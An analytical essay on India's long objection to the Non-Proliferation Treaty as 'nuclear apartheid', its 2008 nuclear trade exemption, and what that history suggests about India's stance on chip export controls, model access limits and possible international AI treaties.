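# India's objection to "nuclear apartheid" and its position on international AI restrictions

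## The nuclear treaty, AI restrictions and India's place in both

India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that lets five states keep nuclear weapons for the time being and bars every other member from acquiring them. Indian officials have called this arrangement "nuclear apartheid", meaning that it permanently separates the states allowed nuclear weapons from those denied them. In 2008, India won an exception to the trade rules that exporting countries had built around the treaty, without joining it or giving up its weapons. Governments and companies now argue about who may buy advanced AI chips, who may use the strongest AI models, and whether countries should jointly limit the development of such models. People discussing India's part in that argument often cite the nuclear precedent.

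India has rejected the NPT for more than half a century, and it may well refuse an AI treaty it considers unequal. But it also negotiated its way into nuclear trade, so it may accept limits on AI if the terms suit it. Which is more likely depends a good deal on what the NPT requires and on which AI restrictions people have in mind, because the term covers measures that have little in common.

### The NPT's bargain

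The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles, four of which set out the bargain between the nuclear-weapon states and the other parties. Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons to anyone or helping any other state make them. Article II bars the other parties from receiving, making or otherwise acquiring them. In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and a right to share in equipment, materials and know-how. Article VI commits all parties, including the nuclear-weapon states, to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament.

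Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so: the United States first tested a device in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, the United Kingdom in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964 (US Department of Energy, 2021). India exploded its first device in 1974, so it can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, which today would mean giving up its arsenal. Changing the date is close to impossible because Article VIII requires every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty to approve an amendment.

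The treaty is also more exact about inspections than about disarmament. A non-nuclear-weapon state that joins now must open talks on inspections by the day it joins, and the resulting agreement must take effect within eighteen months. Article VI, on disarmament, contains no deadline firmer than "at an early date" and no means of checking compliance. The drafters gave members one opportunity to let the treaty lapse, at a conference after 25 years that would decide whether it should continue indefinitely or for a fixed period. In May 1995 that conference extended it indefinitely.

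Nearly every state has still joined the treaty. When the UN General Assembly voted on the text in 1968, only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia opposed it, according to the vote list that the IAEA (the International Atomic Energy Agency, which promotes and inspects civil nuclear work) printed with the treaty. India was one of twenty-one countries that abstained, along with France, Brazil and Argentina. The other twenty have all since joined, but India has stayed out, chiefly because its governments object to dividing states into two classes at all.

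The IAEA checks whether treaty members keep their commitments through safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to verify that nuclear material does not go into weapons. According to IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, each year the agency compares what it knows about a country with what the country has declared, plans its checks, carries them out and draws a conclusion. How much it may inspect depends on the country's status. IAEA's *Safeguards agreements* lists 182 states, as of May 2023, with comprehensive agreements, which cover all nuclear material on their territory. The five nuclear-weapon states have "voluntary offer" agreements, under which they propose facilities and the agency chooses among them. India, Pakistan and Israel, all outside the NPT, have agreements that cover only the items listed in them. India therefore already accepts international inspectors at sites it has agreed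 to, but not at its weapons sites.

Supplier groups restrict nuclear trade by setting rules for sellers. The main one is the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), 48 governments that set common conditions for nuclear exports. India is not a member. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* traces the group's founding to India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that a country could use technology acquired for peaceful purposes to build a bomb. The group is not based on a treaty. Its participants decide by consensus and adopt guidelines that are not legally binding, which they apply through their national export laws. One guideline list covers items made specially for nuclear use, whose sale "triggers" a requirement for safeguards in the receiving country. Another covers dual-use goods, such as industrial equipment that could also be used in a weapons programme.

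In 1992 the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the condition that mattered most to India, which required non-nuclear-weapon states to put all their nuclear material under safeguards before they could buy anything on the trigger list. India refused, and could not buy these items until the participating governments agreed in the *India NSG Exemption* (2008) to supply its safeguarded civilian facilities. The group denies that its guidelines discriminate, arguing that participants importing nuclear goods have to give the same assurances as everybody else. That is a fair answer to the complaint that the group favours its participants over other countries, but India's complaint is that the rules favour nuclear-weapon states over non-nuclear-weapon states, and the full-safeguards condition applies only to the latter.

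### Four kinds of AI restriction

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until it performs well. Both training a model and serving it to millions of users take enormous amounts of compute, most of which comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

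Export controls limit access to compute by forbidding companies to sell advanced chips to certain places or buyers without a licence. The United States brought in its latest rule on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, though qualifying buyers with American headquarters are exempt. Exporters also need a licence, wherever the chips are going, if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of compute to companies based in China, Macau or other places under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure that US regulators use for chips. That is roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of recent years,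 which rates a little under 16,000. The rule is meant to stop buyers from renting abroad chips that they may not import, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). India is not one of the five newly added countries. The same rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the January 2025 regulation that had sorted countries into tiers of access.

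A government can also restrict who may use a model instead of restricting chips. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to cut off all foreign nationals from two of its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it could comply only by switching off both models for every customer. It understood the government to be worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and considered the finding far too minor to justify a recall. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the restrictions ended on 30 June.

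Two weeks later, the news agency IANS reported in *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026) that Indian officials were still negotiating with Anthropic and the US authorities for access to Mythos, which they wanted for finding weaknesses in software. American export restrictions were still the main obstacle. Meanwhile, CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, was using other models with an estimated 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos* reported that the agency has since obtained Mythos for controlled tests on limited data in an isolated environment. The supplier or its government can narrow or withdraw this kind of access.

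Under domestic licensing, a government requires companies operating on its territory to get official permission before they train or release certain models. A current American proposal is a partial example. In its June statement, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This power is milder than a duty to get a licence first, but it rests on the same idea, that the state may keep a model off its own market. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reported in November that the Indian government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems. Although this plan resembles licensing, it would steer what particular customers use without requiring anyone to get permission to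 release a model.

Binding international limits on AI development would be legal obligations between states to restrict the building or deployment of frontier AI. States might agree, for instance, not to train models above a certain amount of compute unless inspectors could verify the training. No such treaty is in force, so any current example has to come from diplomacy well short of one. IANS's *PM Modi urges global AI standards, child safety at G7 Summit* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for global AI standards at the G7 summit in Evian, France, in June 2026. Standards can be voluntary, and a country can follow many of them while still building the most powerful model it can. The speech is therefore weak evidence either way about whether India would sign a binding limit.

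People who treat chip controls, limits on users, licensing laws and treaties as the same thing tend to misread Indian statements. Washington imposes chip controls and limits on users without needing India's consent, much as the nuclear suppliers did. New Delhi would write its own licensing law, and a treaty would bind India only if India signed it. An Indian official who denounces chip controls as discriminatory might therefore still accept a treaty that also bound the United States and China, and praise for global standards does not mean an official has accepted such a treaty.

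### Strategic autonomy and who speaks for India

Much of what Indian governments do on the nuclear treaty and AI restrictions reflects strategic autonomy, the foreign policy aim of staying free to decide without being bound to any bloc. The idea descends from non-alignment. Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister from independence in 1947 until 1964, kept India out of both the American and the Soviet alliances during the Cold War but took economic help from both sides. Autonomy in this tradition has never required self-sufficiency, but it includes a dislike of depending on any one supplier who might stop supplying India.

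That dislike extends to AI, where India relies on foreign compute, software frameworks and models, according to Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026). Indian companies are deepening this reliance. Tata Consultancy Services, the IT services firm, has agreed to provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees, according to Anthropic. After the June directive, the government began work on domestically controlled AI infrastructure to soften the effect of any future cut-off, Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. It also sought a guarantee against abrupt cut-offs. ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reported that S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the IT ministry, was in Washington to discuss one on 25 June, while the ban was still in place. Together, these efforts suggest that the government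 is not pursuing self-reliance alone but would not fully trust a guarantee either.

Krishnan's ministry, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, makes most of the government's statements on AI. It handles domestic policy and, as the Mythos negotiations show, bargains abroad over access. The Ministry of External Affairs represents India at summits and in treaty negotiations. It also conducts the country's disarmament diplomacy, so it is a likely place for the nuclear past to influence AI policy, if it does so anywhere in the government. The Principal Scientific Adviser advises the prime minister and cabinet on science and technology, including AI, but does not negotiate for India. A remark from one of these bodies does not necessarily reflect the settled view of the others.

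Indian arguments about international limits on AI fall into roughly five positions. Some people argue that any restriction must impose equal obligations on everyone, including the leading AI powers. A second group accepts that rules will be unequal and wants India to negotiate entry on good terms, as it did in 2008. A third cares most about control over domestic rules and distrusts any agreement that would affect how India governs its own data and technology companies. A fourth thinks the real injustice is that most of the world lacks chips and models, and so puts wider access ahead of limits. A smaller group argues for precaution against catastrophic risk, meaning AI causing mass death or a lasting loss of human control.

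A person or a government can hold several of these positions at once. Modi's formula for AI policy is MANAV, a Hindi word for "human" and an acronym whose five parts include "National Sovereignty" and "Accessible and Inclusive" (Prokerala, *PM Modi calls for human-centric AI and Global Cooperation at G7 Summit*, 2026). Modi can endorse both in a speech, but they could conflict in a negotiation where foreign chips and models came with foreign conditions.

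## The case against a treaty with two classes of states

Indian diplomats worked out most of the equality argument before the NPT existed, in Geneva, where a committee of eighteen countries had been discussing disarmament since 1962. Its members were the United States, the Soviet Union, allies of each, and eight non-aligned states, including India. V. C. Trivedi spoke for India through most of the treaty's drafting.

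India had listed its terms at the UN Disarmament Commission in May 1965. It wanted the nuclear powers not to share their weapons or know-how, never to use the weapons against countries that had none, and to protect those countries through the United Nations. The nuclear powers would also freeze production and start cutting their stocks. In exchange, all other countries would renounce nuclear weapons.

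In 1965 India was also willing to consider a more modest arrangement, in which the inequality would have an end date. Italy suggested that non-nuclear states give up the bomb for a limited period, after which they could reconsider if the nuclear powers had done nothing. Trivedi said the idea could perhaps be "dovetailed into a satisfactory and rational arrangement", which an Italian delegate later quoted to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament.

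### What Trivedi asked for

The negotiators took their instructions from resolution 2028 (XX), the UN General Assembly's *Non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1965). M. C. Chagla, the foreign minister, read out its five principles in the lower house of parliament in March 1967, as the Lok Sabha's *Statement re. Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1967) records. In substance they were:

- no loopholes that would let nuclear or non-nuclear powers proliferate nuclear weapons in any form;
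- an acceptable balance between what the nuclear powers and the others take on;
- a step towards general disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular;
- workable provisions to make the treaty effective;
- freedom for groups of states to ban nuclear weapons from their own regions.

India's case depends heavily on the meaning of "proliferate". The Americans and Soviets used the word for the spread of weapons to new countries. Trivedi used it for any growth in the number of weapons, so a nuclear power building its thousandth bomb was proliferating just as much as a country building its first. The first principle gives this reading some support, since it mentions nuclear powers that proliferate. But it could also just mean nuclear powers that give weapons to their allies, and nobody settled the point.

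Trivedi made the only statement at the committee's twenty-minute meeting on 27 June 1967, according to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1967). To correct two misunderstandings, he said India was neither asking for compensation in return for giving up the bomb nor trying to smuggle disarmament into a treaty about something else. He argued that a halt to production is "non-armament" rather than disarmament, because it removes no existing weapons, and that every country should accept it on the same terms. Disarmament came under a separate principle. Trivedi also resented the "insidious and mischievous allegation" that anyone who objected to a discriminatory treaty must want nuclear weapons. India's policy had not changed after China's recent thermonuclear test.

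The Americans and Soviets had already tabled identical drafts when Trivedi gave his fullest critique on 28 September. His best-known complaint is that there could be no balance between "a platitude on the one hand and a prohibition on the other". Most of the speech, recorded in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Fourth Meeting* (1967), is about amendments. Trivedi wanted the ban on manufacture to cover every party "henceforth", so that the nuclear powers would keep the weapons they had but make no more. He wanted inspectors at all plants that produce weapon-grade material, wherever they were, and did not think uranium mines or ordinary reactors needed the same attention. If other delegations preferred wider inspections, India would agree, provided that the nuclear powers accepted them too. This meant deleting the words "non-nuclear-weapon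 States" from the inspection article.

He also pointed out that the draft did nothing to stop the nuclear powers from stationing weapons abroad or training allied troops to use them. He added that the draft, read literally, allowed one nuclear-weapon state to help another build more weapons.

One amendment is inconsistent with the others. Trivedi asked the drafters to drop all references to nuclear explosives for peaceful purposes, which engineers then hoped to use for work such as digging canals, and offered international regulation in return. But a device that can excavate a harbour can also destroy a city, and India later described its own 1974 test as a peaceful explosion. This exemption would have been a larger loophole than any Trivedi found in the superpowers' draft.

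When told that the nuclear powers would never stop production and that India should be realistic, Trivedi answered that realism applies to everybody. He argued that expecting restraint from the nuclear powers was no less realistic than expecting threatened countries to welcome a treaty that left them less secure. His position also had precedent, since British and French delegates had themselves argued in the 1950s that only a general halt to production would stop the bomb from spreading.

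### What the final text gave India

Trivedi called a disarmament programme the ideal solution but accepted that the nuclear powers would not consider it. He proposed instead a separate article affirming their resolve to take meaningful steps, linked to the treaty's review conferences. The superpowers tabled a second pair of identical drafts on 18 January 1968 and a joint draft on 11 March, according to the negotiating history by Mohamed Shaker, a former member of the Egyptian delegation. The January text included what became Article VI, the duty to negotiate on disarmament in good faith. This was close to what Trivedi had said India would accept, and arguably a little stronger.

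India gained nothing on production and inspection, since the limits still applied only to the non-nuclear-weapon states. New Left Review's *Aims, Limitations and Achievements* shares the Indian view that the obligations were lopsided, and reports that U Maung Maung of Burma pressed a similar case in the committee. Later Indian statements usually put the failure to disarm first, but the Geneva record suggests that India's larger defeat in 1968 was over equal restraint.

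### Three complaints with different remedies

Indian speakers tend to combine several arguments under the word "discriminatory". Separating them is useful because a concession that answers one may not address another.

The complaint about unequal obligations starts from the premise that a treaty against a dangerous activity should bind everyone who engages in it. The NPT forbids some parties to make nuclear weapons and requires inspections only of those parties, while the states that have made the most may keep making them. On this view, the treaty is unjust even if it works. If every state stopped making nuclear weapons, most of this objection would disappear without anyone dismantling existing warheads.

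Disarmament matters to this case because a country might accept inequality for a while, and whether it should depends on how the inequality ends. If Article VI cannot compel the nuclear powers to disarm, the division into classes is permanent in practice, despite the hopes in the preamble. The remedy is a timetable for disarmament. A fixed expiry date for the whole treaty might also work, since it would give the non-nuclear states something to bargain with.

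The security complaint is that no government should give up a means of defence if that leaves it exposed, whether or not the treaty is fair. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, China had tested a bomb in 1964, and India had no ally obliged to defend it. Chagla told parliament that India had "a special problem of security against nuclear attack or nuclear blackmail". Either a dependable guarantee from a nuclear power or an Indian bomb would have met this concern, but neither would have resolved the other two complaints.

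Trivedi tied the three together with a principle that Washington and Moscow had accepted in 1961, that disarmament measures should give no state a military advantage and should ensure security equally for all. Equal security could mean that every state gives up the bomb or that every state that feels threatened can have one, and in 1967 Trivedi plainly meant the former.

### The search for a guarantee

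The archives show that India took the security complaint seriously in private. In April 1967, a few weeks after Chagla told parliament that India was under no country's nuclear umbrella, the prime minister's secretary, L. K. Jha, travelled to Moscow and Washington to seek one. Kennedy argues in *India's Nuclear Odyssey* that such efforts partly worked. India never got a formal commitment, but in the 1960s and 1970s it had the superpowers' implicit support against China, which made the question of building a bomb less urgent.

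Some Indians suspected at the time that the government's other objections were not serious. P. Ramamurti, an opposition member, told the Lok Sabha in May 1967 that the government seemed to object only to the lack of a guarantee against nuclear attack (*Half-an-Hour Discussion*, 1967). If he was right, India would have accepted second-class status in return for adequate protection, and the equality argument was a way to bargain for better terms. In his September speech, Trivedi told the committee that security assurances "are not the same thing as security" and came second to a halt in production. He may have said this on principle, or because the assurances on offer were poor. The assurance that the Security Council gave in June 1968 promised little beyond what the UN Charter already required.

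The internal papers do not show that the principle was a sham, though. In a secret note of August 1966, the foreign ministry envisaged India signing a treaty that met the UN principles and allowed it to leave if its supreme interests were at risk. Nair (1966), in *Telegram from Joint Secretary to the Ministry for External Affairs*, adds that a weapons programme would be prohibitively expensive and that conventional arms and economic development came first. A government already set on building the bomb is unlikely to have written this in internal papers. But Nair also records that India wanted nuclear "status" for countries with advanced nuclear technology and no weapons. India stood to gain most from that category. Officials could defend it as a way to remove the bomb's prestige, but they were also seeking higher standing for India.

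By April 1968, India was deciding how to refuse the treaty. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, Haksar (1968) told Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that India should judge the treaty "in terms of our own interests". He compared it with the peace treaty with Japan, which India had declined to sign because it was "unequal and discriminatory". A committee of senior civil servants had wanted to vote against one paragraph of the UN resolution, but a cover note on the papers in *Note from Ambassador M.A. Husain, 'NPT and Security Assurances'* (Husain, 1968) suggested abstaining on it.

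IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study by an Indian defence think tank, draws the fairly cynical conclusion from these documents that India decided to reject the treaty before the joint draft reached the committee in March, and presented an idealist cause while keeping its weapons option open. The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because India had seen official texts in August 1967 and the following January and did not need to wait until March to know what it disliked. The point about the weapons option is stronger. Jayita Sarkar's history *Ploughshares and Swords* (2022) supports it, describing a programme whose leaders valued freedom of action and built civilian facilities that could also serve military ends. An argument from principle that kept every option open was very convenient for them. That does not make the argument bad, but we can infer little from India's refusal in 1968 about what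 it would have done if the principle had conflicted with its interests.

### From a disarmament plan to a refusal

India tested a nuclear device in 1974, drew sanctions for it, and then built no arsenal for more than a decade. In June 1988, Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi presented the UN General Assembly with a plan to eliminate all nuclear weapons by 2010. The plan would begin with deep American and Soviet cuts and a halt to the production of weapons and weapon-grade material. Countries able to build nuclear weapons would promise not to, and a new treaty would replace the NPT. Later stages would bring in the other nuclear powers and then eliminate the remaining weapons under international verification.

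This is the most complete answer to the equality argument that India ever proposed. Every state has obligations from the first stage, the inequality has an end date, and India's own restraint is part of the bargain. The nuclear powers ignored it. Kennedy counts the failure of Gandhi's diplomacy and fading Soviet support among the causes of the undeclared arsenal that India built in the late 1980s. So Gandhi was offering to give up an option that his government would soon turn into weapons. A sympathetic reader will see a sincere offer, with the weapons as insurance in case it failed. But it is hard to rule out that building weapons was the real policy, because no nuclear power ever tested the offer by accepting it.

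India had no vote in 1995, when the NPT's members made the treaty permanent. Its next chance to resist was the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. India had called for an end to testing as early as 1954 and joined the negotiations willingly. But in 1996 its ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, blocked the text there. When other states took it to the General Assembly, she told them that India would never sign "this unequal treaty, not now, nor later". Only India, Bhutan and Libya voted against it.

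The test ban sets the same rules for every party, but Ghose called it "unequal" because those rules affected states very differently. Countries that had run hundreds of tests could maintain and even refine their weapons with computer simulations and laboratory experiments, while a country that had tested once would be stuck at that stage. The treaty also set no timetable for disarmament, and it could enter into force only if 44 named states, including India, ratified it. Indians saw the ratification rule as an attempt to pressure them into joining. The point about simulations is serious, and it extends the equality argument from rules that name two classes of states to identical rules that freeze an existing lead. India had also changed its security argument, and now told the negotiators openly that the treaty would limit its own defence.

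### Jaswant Singh's essay

India tested five nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. Pakistan held its own tests before the end of the month, and both countries faced sanctions. *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh, 1998), published that autumn in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*, is the best-known defence of the Indian tests. Jaswant Singh, then the prime minister's adviser on defence and foreign affairs, argues that a country's security in a nuclear world lies either in global disarmament or in "equal and legitimate security for all". India had asked for disarmament for fifty years and the nuclear powers had refused, so in his view only the second option remained.

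Singh uses the phrase "nuclear apartheid" only once outside the title, to describe "differentiated standards of national security" rather than the NPT's unequal obligations. By his account, most of the world already lived under nuclear protection: North America, Europe and Russia in one security framework, Latin America through its ties with Washington, and Japan, South Korea and Australasia under the American umbrella. China had its own weapons, so only "Africa and southern Asia" were left out.

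Singh's map makes his case look stronger than it is. Russia's partnership with NATO included no promise of nuclear defence, and Latin American governments had responded to the danger by making their region a nuclear-free zone. Indonesia and Malaysia had no nuclear umbrella either. African states, which Singh counts among the excluded, signed a treaty in 1996 to keep nuclear weapons off their continent. Many countries were in the position Singh calls intolerable without concluding that they needed the bomb.

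The essay's argument is stronger on India's neighbours, which set the country apart. Singh accuses China of helping Pakistan's weapons programme in "flagrant violation of the NPT" and the United States of ignoring it. If members break the treaty to arm a rival, a country outside it has reason to doubt that the regime protects anyone. It is somewhat ironic that India rested its case on breaches of a treaty it had refused to sign, but Trivedi had asked in 1967 for inspections to catch this kind of transfer and had named China as the likely source.

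Singh calls 1995 the turning point. He writes that India could have lived with an undeclared option until the treaty's indefinite extension made nuclear weapons permanently legitimate. The chronology partly supports him. American satellites spotted preparations for an Indian test in December 1995, under a Congress government, so the idea did not originate with Singh's party, the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). But the approaching test ban explains the timing at least as well. The extension also left Article VI in force. Singh himself cites the International Court of Justice, which held unanimously in July 1996 that states must pursue and conclude disarmament negotiations. That obligation is hard to reconcile with his claim that the extension made the weapons permanently legitimate.

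His attack on the test ban has a similar weakness. Singh says that requiring India's ratification broke the rule that a treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that has not accepted it. But the clause imposed no obligation on India. If India stayed out, the treaty would fail to take effect, as it has to this day. A few pages later, Singh writes that India would hold no more tests and was willing to make that promise formal, so "all that remains is its actual signature". The treaty was no more equal than when Ghose swore that India would never sign it, but India had since carried out its tests. India has still not signed, but it has kept to its moratorium on testing, which fits the description in CFR's *India and Security Norms in the Liberal International Order* of a country that aligns with nuclear restraint while remaining outside the regime.

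Singh's central question is this: if deterrence works in the West, "by what reasoning will it not work in India?" The charge of hypocrisy is hard to answer, but the same reasoning would also justify tests by Pakistan, Iran or any other state with a hostile neighbour. Singh accepts this for Pakistan, which he calls a nuclear weapons state like India, but he does not say which states, if any, the reasoning would exclude. One section of the essay is headed "Join the Club", whereas Trivedi asked the nuclear powers to stop making bombs.

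Singh presents the tests as a continuation of Indian policy since the first years of independence. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* calls them a fundamental shift, caused by a new consensus among leaders that the bomb was essential and by the public's eagerness for international recognition. Both descriptions are partly right. India had kept the nuclear option open throughout, but Nair wrote in 1966 that weapons should not be a symbol of status, and by 1998 Singh was calling them "a key indicator of state power".

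The official reasons also varied with the audience. Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee's letter to President Clinton emphasized China. Pravada's *Nuclear Weapons and Security* notes that ministers stressed Pakistan at home, and that by December Vajpayee was saying only that nuclear weapons served the same defensive purpose as conventional ones. Strobe Talbott, who negotiated with Singh for the United States, gave more weight to the long quarrel over the treaty, and in *Engaging India* (Brookings) he traces the tests to "long-festering differences" over the rules. George Perkovich, whose *India's Nuclear Bomb* (1999) is still the standard history, puts less weight on foreign threats than Singh does and more on domestic causes, including lobbying by Indian scientists and a desire for international standing.

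### Race, caste and the word "apartheid"

Singh never mentions race, though the word "apartheid" implies it. In the 1967 debate, the socialist leader Ram Manohar Lohia had been more direct, observing that the white nations held their tests in the Pacific, among coloured peoples, and not in the Atlantic. He was wrong about the detail, since the Americans also tested in Nevada and the Soviets at home, but France's tests in the Algerian desert and then Polynesia fit his point. Lohia compared the five nuclear powers to Brahmins, the highest caste, and everyone else to Bhangis, who were made to clean latrines. He argued that a treaty that only stopped the bomb from spreading would leave the Bhangis where they were, and that the weapons should be either abolished or open to all. Chagla accepted this ranking of states but replied that India belonged to "an intermediate caste", because it could build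 a bomb and had chosen not to.

The political scientist Shampa Biswas examined this kind of rhetoric, and whether race serves as a "postcolonial resource", in a 2001 article. She accepts that Western fears about who can be trusted with the bomb draw on old ideas about irrational Asians. But she argues that the BJP used the charge of racial hierarchy to rally a nation it defined in Hindu terms, so protesting against India's exclusion abroad helped to hide exclusion within India. This is a criticism of the people making the argument, and the NPT could be unjust whoever says so. It does, however, weaken the claim that India was speaking for the world's excluded, because ordinary Indians, especially Muslims, had no say in what was done in the name of their dignity.

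South Africa's own record is a more awkward problem for the analogy. The apartheid government built six nuclear bombs, then dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. In 1995, Nelson Mandela's government supported extending the treaty indefinitely and helped to broker the extension. The people with the best claim to the word "apartheid" did not think it described the treaty, or at least not well enough to let the treaty lapse.

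Many Indians did not accept that an unfair treaty justified an Indian bomb. A critic in Himal, a South Asian magazine, argued that India had been safer before May 1998 than ten years earlier because its relations with China, Bangladesh and Sri Lanka had improved. The critic dismissed talk of fighting nuclear apartheid as an apology for the bomb, and recalled that India had called deterrence "abhorrent" in its own doctrine. Later events weakened the government's case. Pakistan's tests cancelled most of India's advantage within weeks, and the two countries fought a war at Kargil the next year.

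Critics could oppose the bomb without defending the nuclear powers. N. D. Jayaprakash, writing for an Indian anti-nuclear coalition, accuses those powers of playing "con games" with the United Nations over disarmament since 1946. APLN's *What Did India Gain by Getting the Bomb* argues that India would be better off if no country, including India, had nuclear weapons, though it does not ask India to disarm alone. These writers accepted Trivedi's premises but rejected Singh's conclusion.

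### Why most countries signed anyway

Nearly 190 countries have joined a treaty that India calls unfair. The usual explanation is that a state without nuclear ambitions gains more from its neighbours' promises than it loses by making its own. Brazil and Argentina, or Egypt and Libya, have more to fear from each other's bombs than from France's. Graham and Shaw (1998) say that a shared belief that more nuclear states would harm international security contributed to the treaty's extension in 1995. Thomas Graham led the American campaign for the extension, so he is not a neutral source, but the explanation fits what many small countries did.

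They consented without enthusiasm. According to Bertrand Goldschmidt, the French official who later chaired the IAEA's board, industrialised countries also demanded disarmament in the 1960s, but most of them worried more about losing civilian nuclear business to rivals that faced no inspections. To win votes in the UN General Assembly, the sponsors rewrote the resolution in May 1968 to put more stress on peaceful nuclear cooperation, according to the Assembly's record of the debate. States that sign on such terms accept the bargain without agreeing that it is equal, so India can fairly say that their consent does not answer its first complaint.

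India's security position did differ from that of most states. China, the neighbour it feared, was already in the privileged class, so the treaty could not take away China's weapons as it could prevent Libya from acquiring them. But India's other neighbour, Pakistan, offered several times in the 1980s to join the NPT if India joined at the same time. India refused, arguing that the problem was global, not regional. Accepting would have left India facing China without a bomb, but it might also have spared India a nuclear-armed Pakistan. Singh's essay complains at length about Pakistan's weapons but does not mention the offer.

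A nuclear treaty without two classes of states now exists. In 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for every party. India stayed away from the negotiations and has said that it is not bound by the result. It says it would prefer talks in Geneva that include the nuclear powers, none of which has joined the ban. India has a respectable reason for this position, because equal rules mean little if the strongest states ignore them. But the position makes India's demand much stricter than it first sounds, because equal terms do not satisfy India unless the United States, Russia and China are also bound by them. Until they are, India keeps its weapons, as the other nuclear-armed states do.

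## The case for negotiating an exception

India's demand for equal rules never changed the NPT. From 2005, Manmohan Singh, a Congress prime minister unrelated to Jaswant Singh, instead asked the nuclear powers to exempt India from their existing rules.

Indians who defend this choice argue that strong states seldom rewrite rules because an excluded country finds them unfair, but sometimes make an exception for a country that has built the technology anyway and looks useful as a partner. They conclude that India should build first and negotiate afterwards. IDSA's *Good Day for India?*, a comment on the first announcement, expected the deal to help with India's energy needs and give Delhi more weight in nuclear diplomacy.

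### A shortage of uranium

India was bargaining partly from weakness, because its reactors were running out of fuel. The country has little uranium, and much of its ore is low-grade. Most of its power reactors follow a Canadian design that burns natural uranium, and by the mid-2000s Indian mines, which also supplied the weapons programme, could not keep up with demand from new reactors. In the financial year 2008–09, India's reactors produced only about half the electricity they could have. The two oldest, built by Americans at Tarapur near Mumbai, needed enriched uranium, which India had to get from abroad.

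Nuclear power supplied only 2.8% of India's electricity in 2006, so the uranium shortage threatened the nuclear programme's growth more than the national grid. It also forced India to choose between using its uranium for electricity and using it for bombs. K. Subrahmanyam, an influential strategist who backed the deal, wrote in 2005 that India should list as many power reactors as possible as civilian, run them on imported uranium and save its own for weapons. Foreign critics later accused India of seeking imported fuel for this purpose.

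### How the deal came together

President George W. Bush and Manmohan Singh announced the exchange in Washington on 18 July 2005. Their *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005) said India would acquire "the same benefits and advantages" as other states with advanced nuclear technology. Bush promised to ask Congress to change American law and allies to change international rules. Singh promised to separate India's civilian nuclear sites from its military ones and open the civilian sites to the IAEA. India would also keep up its moratorium on testing, tighten its export controls, and support a treaty to end production of material for bombs.

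The two governments described the deal differently at home. According to the Arms Control Association, the American diplomat Nicholas Burns told reporters the next day that "we are not recognizing India as a nuclear-weapon state". Ten days later Singh assured parliament that nothing in the statement limited the weapons programme. The two claims are compatible, and each government needed to make its own claim to win its legislature's approval for the deal.

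Indian officials then had to separate the civilian and military parts of a nuclear programme that had developed as a single system, with weapons work as an offshoot of research on power. The Ministry of External Affairs' *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006) offered to open 14 of the 22 power reactors that were running or under construction to inspectors. This would raise the inspected share of capacity from 19% to 65% by 2014. But six of the 14 were foreign-supplied reactors already covered by safeguards, so the new concession was eight small Indian reactors.

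Eight other power reactors stayed closed to inspectors, as did India's two fast breeders, which are designed to make more plutonium than they consume. India could also leave a harmless facility off the civilian list if it stood inside a larger strategic site, and India alone would decide which future reactors counted as civilian. It did agree to shut CIRUS, the research reactor that had made the plutonium for the 1974 test. The Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal* points out that Singh had told Indian lawmakers the 65% figure days before Bush arrived in Delhi to settle the plan, and the Americans accepted that figure.

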